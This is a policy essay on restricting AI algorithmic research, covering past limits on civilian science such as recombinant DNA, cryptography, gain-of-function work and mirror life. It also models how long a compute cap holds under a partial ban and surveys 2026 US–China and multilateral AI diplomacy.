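Drafters could reduce the damage by requiring officials to answer a researcher's question within, say, thirty days and treating silence as permission. They could also limit criminal penalties to people who knew that their work was prohibited. Both changes would make cheating slightly easier. A researcher could hide a dangerous project among hundreds of routine requests and wait for the deadline to pass. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a scientist knew the work was prohibited, even when officials had found it hard to classify.

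## Learning from restrictions on civilian science

Governments can sometimes slow research without a criminal law. In four fields of civilian science, researchers or their funding agencies restricted work that promised real benefits, and scientists usually helped write the rules.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 American biologists showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. The technique, called recombinant DNA, raised fears that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal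 viruses into bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included several pioneers of the technique, admitted that the danger was only potential.

The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories that worked openly respected it. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and they could expect the wait to end because the letter also called for an international meeting. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, only seven months after the letter.

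The participants replaced the pause with rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants kept a few experiments off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

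NIH's grant conditions had some force. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco found that they had cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, so they destroyed the clones and repeated the work. But NIH could only ask companies to comply, and Congress did not pass the bills that would have covered them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then passed an ordinance that applied to anyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, including companies.

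NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as experience revealed no special hazard, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Scientists had accepted the pause partly because they could see a way to resume their research. Asilomar could offer one because the feared hazard was an organism, which can be kept in a sealed room, whereas a training method cannot be contained in the same way once other people know how it works.

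### Cryptography

Cryptography is a closer comparison because the hazard lay in the knowledge itself. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) worried that university research would help other governments break American codes and protect their own. Its director, Bobby Inman, first wanted a law modelled on nuclear secrecy. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes his bill as "dead on arrival".

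Inman then asked for talks, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

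In 1981 the group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA at the same time as they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or accept the panel's advice. George Davida, whose own invention the government had briefly made secret, was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

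Accounts conflict on how far researchers complied. Pierce (1984) judged in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, while Landau gives 35 in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. Both report that the NSA objected to two. Landau reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 by January 1988.

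The later figure suggests that Pierce's verdict was premature. It amounts to roughly 75 to 80 papers a year, in a field that published fewer than 100 in 1982, though the field had since grown. Landau also knew of at least one researcher who withheld work at the NSA's request. The agency said in 1989 that it approved about 93% of papers, so most authors gave up little by complying.

The agency could do little about the rest, as events that year also showed. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Ralph Merkle of Xerox wrote a paper on fast, cheap encryption, which Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish. One of Merkle's reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a consultant, who broke no criminal law by sending it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world.

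The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it had already missed one at the grant stage, when it reviewed and approved the application that funded Ron Rivest's work on the RSA encryption method. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for the NSA to spot the threat. Inspectors reading AI research plans would have the same trouble, probably more often. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had only a few dozen researchers, few problem papers and one agency that understood the subject.

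Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The NSA had meanwhile turned to methods it controlled better, including research grants and technical standards. In the 1970s it had pressed IBM to cut the key length from 64 bits to 48 in the cipher that became the federal encryption standard. They settled on 56, which made the code easier to break than 64 would have. Such standards don't legally bind private firms, but the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that firms often treat them as best practice. Firms did resist two later standards that conflicted with what they already used.

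Inman, the review's main sponsor, later said the new methods had spread more slowly than he feared and had done less damage. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he also came to wish that strong civilian encryption had arrived sooner. The review had, for a time, restrained the research behind such encryption.

### Pathogens made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

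Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume. Five of the ten concerned MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines, which technically meant making a dangerous virus better at infecting a mammal.

The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when a government panel began to review proposals case by case. The panel reviewed work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and the best-known dispute over that definition concerned NIH-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH said the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. NIH's critics thought the rules were meant to cover experiments that made such viruses grow better.

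On 5 May 2025, a day before a broader 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order directed officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy within 120 days. In June, NIH (2025) refused to consider exceptions for projects that met the definition, and gave grant recipients until the end of the month to review their own work for other such projects.

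NIH officials then disagreed over whether the boundary should take in only projects judged dangerous or every project that might be. According to the NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, called that assessment inappropriate and ordered a pause for the whole list. Press reports put the list at about 40 projects, including studies of tuberculosis.

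Officials missed the September deadline (Reason, 2025) and released the new policy almost eleven months late. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an assessment of what the research could lead to. Drafters of AI rules have found this approach, definition by effect, very hard to apply.

The United States Government (2026) policy bars federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only has the "potential" to produce such an outcome may go ahead if an independent body finds that it doesn't meet the stricter definition. "Potential" requires a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts. The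 policy puts no number on either phrase, so whether a project is forbidden or reviewable depends on whether its risk is judged "substantial" or only "non-trivial".

The policy has stronger enforcement than its predecessors. A scientist whose project unexpectedly falls under its restrictions must stop and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

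The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gave them until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until mid-January 2027 to do most of the rest. A scientist whose project stopped in mid-2025 could therefore wait more than eighteen months for the procedure that might allow it to resume.

Federal funding rules also cover some privately funded work. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must assess all its research in the field and report dangerous projects that others pay for. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The 2025 order asked for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal funding, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, but stopping it entirely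 would take a new statute, according to the policy. Abroad, the government can refuse to fund laboratories and attach conditions to its grants, but a laboratory with other funding can ignore it.

Purely computational work mostly stays legal, even when scientists use it to design new organisms. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House policy calls for monitoring AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. In effect, the restriction begins when someone plans to make the organism.

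### Mirror life

Life's main molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science*. They urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The scientists wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these might make longer-lasting drugs.

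Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. The American policy of July 2026 reinforced the norm by barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which a footnote classifies as dangerous gain-of-function research.

The appeal has gone well so far, but it asked scientists to give up little. It described a mirror bacterium as at least a decade away, and few careers or companies depended on making one. Intermediate steps pose a harder question. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before building one, and the American footnote mentions only organisms.

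### How far each lever reached

| Field | Main lever | Work abroad | Privately funded work | Way back to permitted research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Professional norm, then NIH grants | Scientists joined the pause; other governments wrote their own rules | Voluntary, apart from local laws | Graded containment, relaxed with experience |
| Cryptography | Voluntary review of papers | None | The same voluntary review | A decision on each paper |
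| Enhanced pathogens | US federal funding | Conditions on US grants | Assessment and reporting where an institution also takes federal money | Exemptions after 2014; since 2026, review of "potential" cases only |
| Mirror bacteria | Professional norm, with US funding since 2026 | An international appeal that binds nobody | The norm alone | Compelling evidence of safety |

None of the four relied mainly on requiring a licence to do the research, and only the norms spread to other countries without a government's help. Norms also have a serious gap. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was building a large secret programme that would use the new techniques.

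### Which levers exist for AI

Conditions on research grants would miss most frontier AI work, because companies fund it. A government could borrow from the pathogen policy and require any company that sells it AI to certify that no part of the company does prohibited research. The policy makes compliance "material" to federal payments, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that act, a firm that makes a false statement can owe three times the government's loss. The act also lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which would give AI researchers a reason to report violations.

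But a company can decline the contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four leading AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with what they spend on computing. The threat would be stronger if it covered every federal agency and the cloud companies that supply the developers.

Journals and conferences are weaker still. Reviewing papers suited the NSA's aim because the agency feared publication, but an AI treaty also has to stop companies from using methods they never publish. A review that caught only university papers would let the leading companies keep using their secret methods while depriving everyone else of open ones. It could still slow the spread of a dangerous method from a university, but somebody like Gilmore could now send the method to far more than 8,000 sites in an afternoon.

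Specific requests seem to work better than general ones. Pierce notes that voluntary press censorship largely failed in the United States in the First World War but worked fairly well in the Second, when officials issued a narrow code that named the kinds of military information to withhold. The 1974 letter was also narrow. A request to defer, say, training across scattered sites might win more cooperation than a request to avoid anything that brings superintelligence closer.

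A professional norm would be harder to establish in AI than it was in biology. Berg and his colleagues could see who was working on recombinant DNA because everyone wanted to publish, while AI companies hide their methods from each other. AI researchers would also be giving up work that already earns money. But only a few companies can train the largest models, so an agreement among their leaders could cover much of the large-scale research, if each could check on the others.

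Controlling access to chips is probably the closest equivalent in AI to using NIH grants to restrict research. Researchers need chips whoever employs them, and so few companies make chips that a licensing rule could reach private laboratories and other countries. But such a rule would restrict only experiments that need many chips.

AI research also lacks agreed conditions for resuming after a pause. Asilomar's graded rules depended on containment, and the mirror-life appeal would lapse if new evidence showed the organism to be safe. Scher and colleagues would want years of success on safety problems before lifting their restrictions, but nobody has settled which results would count. Without agreed criteria, a pause on algorithmic research could resemble the 2025 suspension, in which scientists stopped work before the government had decided how they could resume.

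## Calculating what a partly obeyed restriction achieves

Most of the restrictions on civilian science let some work continue, and a ban on algorithmic research would too. A partly obeyed ban may still be worth having, because a limit on training compute stays effective longer when methods improve slowly, and a rough calculation shows how much longer.

### The time until a fixed limit fails

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at *L* FLOP, and governments want to prevent a model that would need *T* FLOP with today's methods. If better algorithms multiply efficiency by *g* each year, the model will need only *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The limit fails when that figure has fallen to *L*, which happens after:

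*t* = ln(*T*/*L*) / ln(*g*)

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, so this example assumes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eight times the speculative estimate for GPT-5 and 500 times the limit. Efficiency gains would close that gap in 5.7 years if efficiency tripled every year, in 3.5 years if it grew sixfold a year, and in 1.5 years if it grew sixtyfold a year.

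The sixtyfold figure is a rate for catching up, so it applies to this example only if someone has already trained the target model. If the halt begins before then, one of the lower rates is more likely.

Because the formula uses logarithms, lowering the limit helps less than one might expect. At a threefold annual gain, cutting the limit to a tenth adds 2.1 years, whereas halving the pace of research adds 5.7 years.

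*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. That is right if they want no progress at all, since models trained at the limit start improving immediately. It is too pessimistic if they only want to keep a distant model out of reach, unless the gap is small or methods improve very fast.

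At a threefold gain, a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could train the target model in a year-long run starting about seven years from now. That run could start less than eighteen months after the limit stops preventing a declared laboratory from training the model.

### How much research would remain

Scher speculates that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level, but that depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. Even if effort falls that far, progress may fall less.

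If effort falls to a fraction *f* of its former level, a simple way to allow for this is:

*t* = ln(*T*/*L*) / (*f*ᵏ × ln(*g*))

When *k* is 1, the pace of progress is proportional to effort, so a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the pace. When *k* is ½, it is proportional to the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort still gives almost a third of the pace. The table shows the wait in years for the same 500-fold gap.

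| Yearly gain before the ban | Full effort | 10% effort, proportional | 10% effort, square root | 1% effort, proportional | 1% effort, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 57 | 18 | 570 | 57 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 35 | 11 | 350 | 35 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 150 | 15 |

These figures, including the 570-year wait, are illustrations, not forecasts. But they suggest that a ban obeyed by nine-tenths of the field could keep a training limit effective for decades instead of years. The limit would also be easier to maintain. To hold the best permitted model at the same capability, officials would have to lower the limit by about 10% a year in the proportional case and 29% in the square-root case, compared with two-thirds without the ban.

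There are good reasons to think *k* is below 1. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so losing half of them slows progress by less than half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect in its model of AI research, as economists commonly do. In a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated how much progress the field would have lost over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. They thought that halving researcher effort would have reduced progress less than halving the fall in the price of computing would have. However, suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The survey also asked about halving effort, which is a much milder change than cutting it by 90%.

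Counting people may also be the wrong way to measure effort. Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on the computing used for experiments, partly to keep the model simple. If that is close to the truth, a ban that drove away most researchers but left the others with plenty of chips would slow progress much less than the table suggests, and monitoring chips would slow it more than such a ban.

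### Whether the remaining effort grows

The formula also assumes that research produces the yearly gain at a steady rate. But by the rough figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, research inputs have recently had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling.

One reason is that each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and quantity of data. Later improvements tend to take more work. In its model, which follows a standard one in economics, the growth rate of efficiency *A* depends on effort *R* like this:

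*growth rate of A* = constant × *R*ᵏ / *A*ᵇ

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *k* and *b* are equal, efficiency triples each year when effort does, as has happened recently. Setting both to ½ lets us redo the square-root case, again with a 500-fold gap and a threefold gain at the start.

If effort drops to a tenth and stays there, the wait is about 120 years instead of 18. If it triples every year after the drop, as it did before, the wait is less than eight years. In that case the ban adds only about two years to the wait, because a 90% cut undoes the last two years' growth in effort.

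So preventing research effort from growing again may matter more than the size of the first cut. A ban that frightened people at first but that researchers gradually learned to evade would achieve very little. The 120-year estimate is no more reliable than the others, since it assumes that a relationship observed over a few years of rapid growth would hold through a century of almost no growth.

### Gains that depend on scale

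The calculation assumes that a new method helps a run at the limit as much as it helps one 500 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. With full effort, the 500-fold gap would close in about 15 years at the first rate and about 7 at the second. The rate for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is probably between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test whether the rate differs with scale, because its starting models did not cover a wide enough range of training compute.

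According to Josephson, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. He adds that the most important methods behind this saving work best at scale, so part of it might not be available below the draft's limit.

Some kinds of improvement also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software that uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast. Both effects would make the limit last longer than the formula predicts.

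### What developers already have on the first day

The other assumptions mostly err in the opposite direction. The formula starts from today's published methods, but leading laboratories have unpublished ones, and their researchers have ideas they haven't tried yet. If these methods and ideas would together multiply efficiency by ten, the gap on the first day is 50, not 500.

At the old pace of threefold a year, that stock shortens the wait by 2.1 years. At a tenth of the pace, it shortens the wait by 21 years, because rediscovering the same methods would take that long. Old secrets therefore save more time the better a ban works. Long negotiations would also add to the stock, since the agreement can't undo progress made at the old pace during the talks. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

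Developers can also start from existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training. The draft lets developers use up to 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of a 10²⁵ run, to further train a model that existed before the agreement. They can also distil a stronger model into a smaller one or let a model reason for longer before it answers. None of this requires the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example, so the true gap may be smaller than the calculated one.

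### Machines that take over the work

The threat of prison deters people, but not the AI agents working for those who continue the research. Suppose that research effort falls to 10% of its original level, and that agents then make each remaining researcher four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers gave that productivity figure in a survey, and it is probably inflated. Effective effort would then rise to 40% of the original level. At a threefold baseline, this shortens the wait from 57 years to 14 in the proportional case and from 18 to 9 in the square-root case. Later models may raise productivity by more than fourfold.

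If AI systems improved quickly enough, the yearly gain would keep rising, and a formula with a fixed *g* would be badly wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates AI progress with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, which somewhat resembles conditions under a treaty. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

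The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which a treaty would create on purpose, so 49% is probably too high for a world with enforced limits. Even so, states could not count on the long waits in the table if their agreement allowed models capable of replacing researchers.

### A method that needs little computing

A sudden discovery shortens the wait by the number of years the same progress would otherwise have taken. Another discovery with the 7.2-fold saving that Scher and colleagues cite for the Transformer would shorten it by 1.8 years at the old pace and by 18 years at a tenth of that pace. An approach 500 times as efficient would end the wait at once.

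Less research makes such a discovery less likely in any given year, but a long halt gives it more years to happen. If the remaining researchers had a 1% chance each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a breakthrough would be 17% over 18 years and 44% over 57. An average rate of progress does not reflect this risk, so a government should not treat 57 years as a safe period. It should review the limit regularly and assume that it might get little warning of a breakthrough.

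### Slowing everyone or preventing a secret lead

How much leakage governments can tolerate depends on what they want from the ban. If they want time to solve safety problems, they care about how fast the most advanced methods improve anywhere in the world. If they mainly fear a rival, they care about how far its methods could get ahead of their own.

The table shows how much efficiency would improve over ten years if different amounts of research continued. The calculations are based on a field of 30,000 researchers and a threefold baseline, and don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

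| Effort that continues | Researchers | Gain in ten years, proportional | Gain in ten years, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 3 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 300 | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| 0.1% | 30 | 1.01 times | 1.4 times |

Without a ban, efficiency would triple every year and improve about 59,000-fold in ten years. The 32-fold gain equals only about three years of progress at that pace, spread over the decade, so it is still a great success for governments that want to slow AI down. If the researchers worked in many countries and their results leaked, everybody would have the same methods, and officials could lower the limit to match.

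If all 3,000 worked for one government, only that government would have the 32-fold gain. Its methods would be ahead by about three years of progress at the old pace, whereas the best closed models recently led the best open ones by about four months. A rival that had kept its word could not catch up quickly and might not know it was behind.

A programme of 3,000 people would be difficult to hide, so the lower rows are more realistic for a secret effort. Their reassuring figures are averages, and results would vary widely between teams. Most hidden teams of thirty would produce almost nothing in ten years, but an occasional one might find something worth several years of progress, given that only eight people wrote the Transformer paper. A state worried about secret leads has to consider that occasional team. It matters less to a state that wants to slow the whole field, because it adds fairly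 little to the total.

The lead also achieves little without chips. Even with a threefold advantage, sixteen H100s would do less effective computation in a year than one legal training run at the limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s with the 32-fold gain could do the equivalent of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, close to the target in the example. Controlling chips and checking large training runs therefore does more to limit a secret lead than trying to find the last few researchers.

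### Using stored methods after withdrawal

Those checks stop working when a state leaves the agreement. It can then use its secret methods on the large clusters that inspectors used to monitor. Scher and Thiergart note that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run without building a factory first.

Suppose two states each have a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. When the agreement ends, a state that has kept its word needs 146 days to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the target model. A state with stored methods that are three times as efficient needs 49 days, and one with a 32-fold advantage needs less than five. If the state with the 32-fold advantage used the whole 146 days, it could train a model that its rival would need 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

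In practice the advantage would be smaller. Methods that a hidden team had tested on a few chips might fail in a large run, and preparing data and repairing faults takes time with any algorithm. But the team could have planned the run in advance, while its rival's engineers had spent years on other work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state could break out quickly because the chips still exist. They say if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, but this would also let a state that withdrew use its stored methods within days.

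## Getting governments to agree and stay bound

If a state could use its stored methods within days of leaving an agreement, the other parties would want to know how easily it could leave, which depends partly on the legal form of its promise.

### Four forms of commitment

| Form | What the government gives up | Its hold on private laboratories | How it could reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Some reputation, if it breaks its word | Persuasion | A new statement, at any time |
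| Reciprocal pause | The research, while the other side also holds back | Whatever existing laws and contracts allow | An announcement, perhaps with an accusation of cheating |
| Domestic law | Its own companies' research, even if rivals continue | Licences and criminal penalties | Repeal by the legislature |
| Verified treaty | The research and some secrecy | A domestic law that carries out the treaty | Withdrawal, usually after some months' notice |

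The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept a reciprocal pause in nuclear testing, without inspectors, for almost three years from November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States carried out some underground tests that month but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April. A state that left a pause on AI research with a stock of untried training methods could get a similar head start.

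A domestic law binds companies directly, and an American president cannot repeal one alone. But it gives rival states no right to verify compliance, and Congress can repeal it, as it did with its ban on research into low-yield nuclear warheads.

A treaty is slower to make and harder to leave. Two-thirds of the US Senate must consent, and Congress normally has to pass a separate law before the treaty restricts companies. Congress passed that law for the Chemical Weapons Convention eighteen months after ratification. Leaving a treaty is still easier than joining one, since President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. So even a treaty guarantees the other side only a warning period.

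### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

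It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Trump and Xi agreed in May to begin talks and in September to set up a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's account that the two sides would discuss risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The account left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

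Soon afterwards, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told the state broadcaster China Central Television that he understood the channel was already running. The two governments may not have much to share through it yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. A new training algorithm would not count as such an incident.

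Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the two presidents had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

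Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timetable or method. The Chinese account, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention guardrails, but says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

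### What other governments and the companies have promised

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from governments and the European Commission. The call asks companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

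That institution might one day verify a research ban, but the signatories don't ask for a ban. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that they don't outright suggest a slowdown either. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

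The Trump administration has meanwhile reached a voluntary accord with American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that officials and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance. The auditors could help with a later agreement, but for now they would check safety controls, and a company could invent a better optimiser without breaking any of these promises.

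| Step in 2026 | Form | Restriction on algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement | None |
| Understanding on military AI | Oral, as Bessent described it | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | An announced intention | None announced |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Political declaration | None |
| White House accord with companies | Voluntary promises | None |

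The only major proposals to limit research or development are still a bill in Congress called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and drafts by MIRI and others.

### Why both capitals resist limits

Before the September summit, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* that senior US officials doubted anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement, and that some opposed negotiating at all. Trump rejected calls to slow development because he thought regulation would give ground to China, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Shenzhen he said the technology needed watching, but he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already pointed out the gap between Trump's public statements and his diplomats' talks.

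China is reluctant for a different reason. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some reason to, because the United States was restricting China's access to chips while talking about shared risks. American officials, in turn, believe China used its position as the weaker party to win better terms when it joined the World Trade Organization and in talks on hacking under President Obama.

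Two researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security, have suggested what Beijing might accept. Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong argued that AI changes too quickly for a fixed line between safe and dangerous. According to the South Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, he proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for describing risk and adjust their response as the risk changes. They would need common criteria for when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training, but they would not have to share core technology or model parameters.

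That last item comes closer to a restriction than anything the two governments have announced, though it concerns training, not research, and Liu doesn't speak for the government. A response that can vary would suit a field in which any list of dangerous methods soon goes out of date. However, a government that dislikes a response can always argue that the risk hasn't reached the required level. A fixed ceiling on computing may be crude, but even hostile inspectors can usually agree on whether someone has exceeded it.

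Liu's colleague Li Yan is less opposed to fixed lines. Writing for the Hong Kong news site HK01, she suggests that China and the United States begin by notifying each other of major incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios. She thinks multilateral rules could later cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines. One of her conditions is that each side stop trying to cut off the other's supply chain, so the United States would have to give up its main advantage early on.

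People in AI laboratories would rather slow down together than alone. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed pacing AI development in September. The more than 1,200 AI workers who petitioned the US government in July asked only for tools that would make it possible to slow automated research later. These positions are reasonable for people whose competitors would overtake them if they stopped. Anthropic's Sarah Heck said "You cannot do safety from second place," a less cooperative conclusion drawn from the same fear of being overtaken.

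McBride and Thierer (2025) reject binding limits altogether in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They argue that states cheat on such agreements when their security or prosperity is at stake, that rivals would use American restraint to catch up, and that monitoring would require deeper access to models, data and code than anyone is likely to grant. They consider nuclear weapons easier to limit because they depend on scarce materials.

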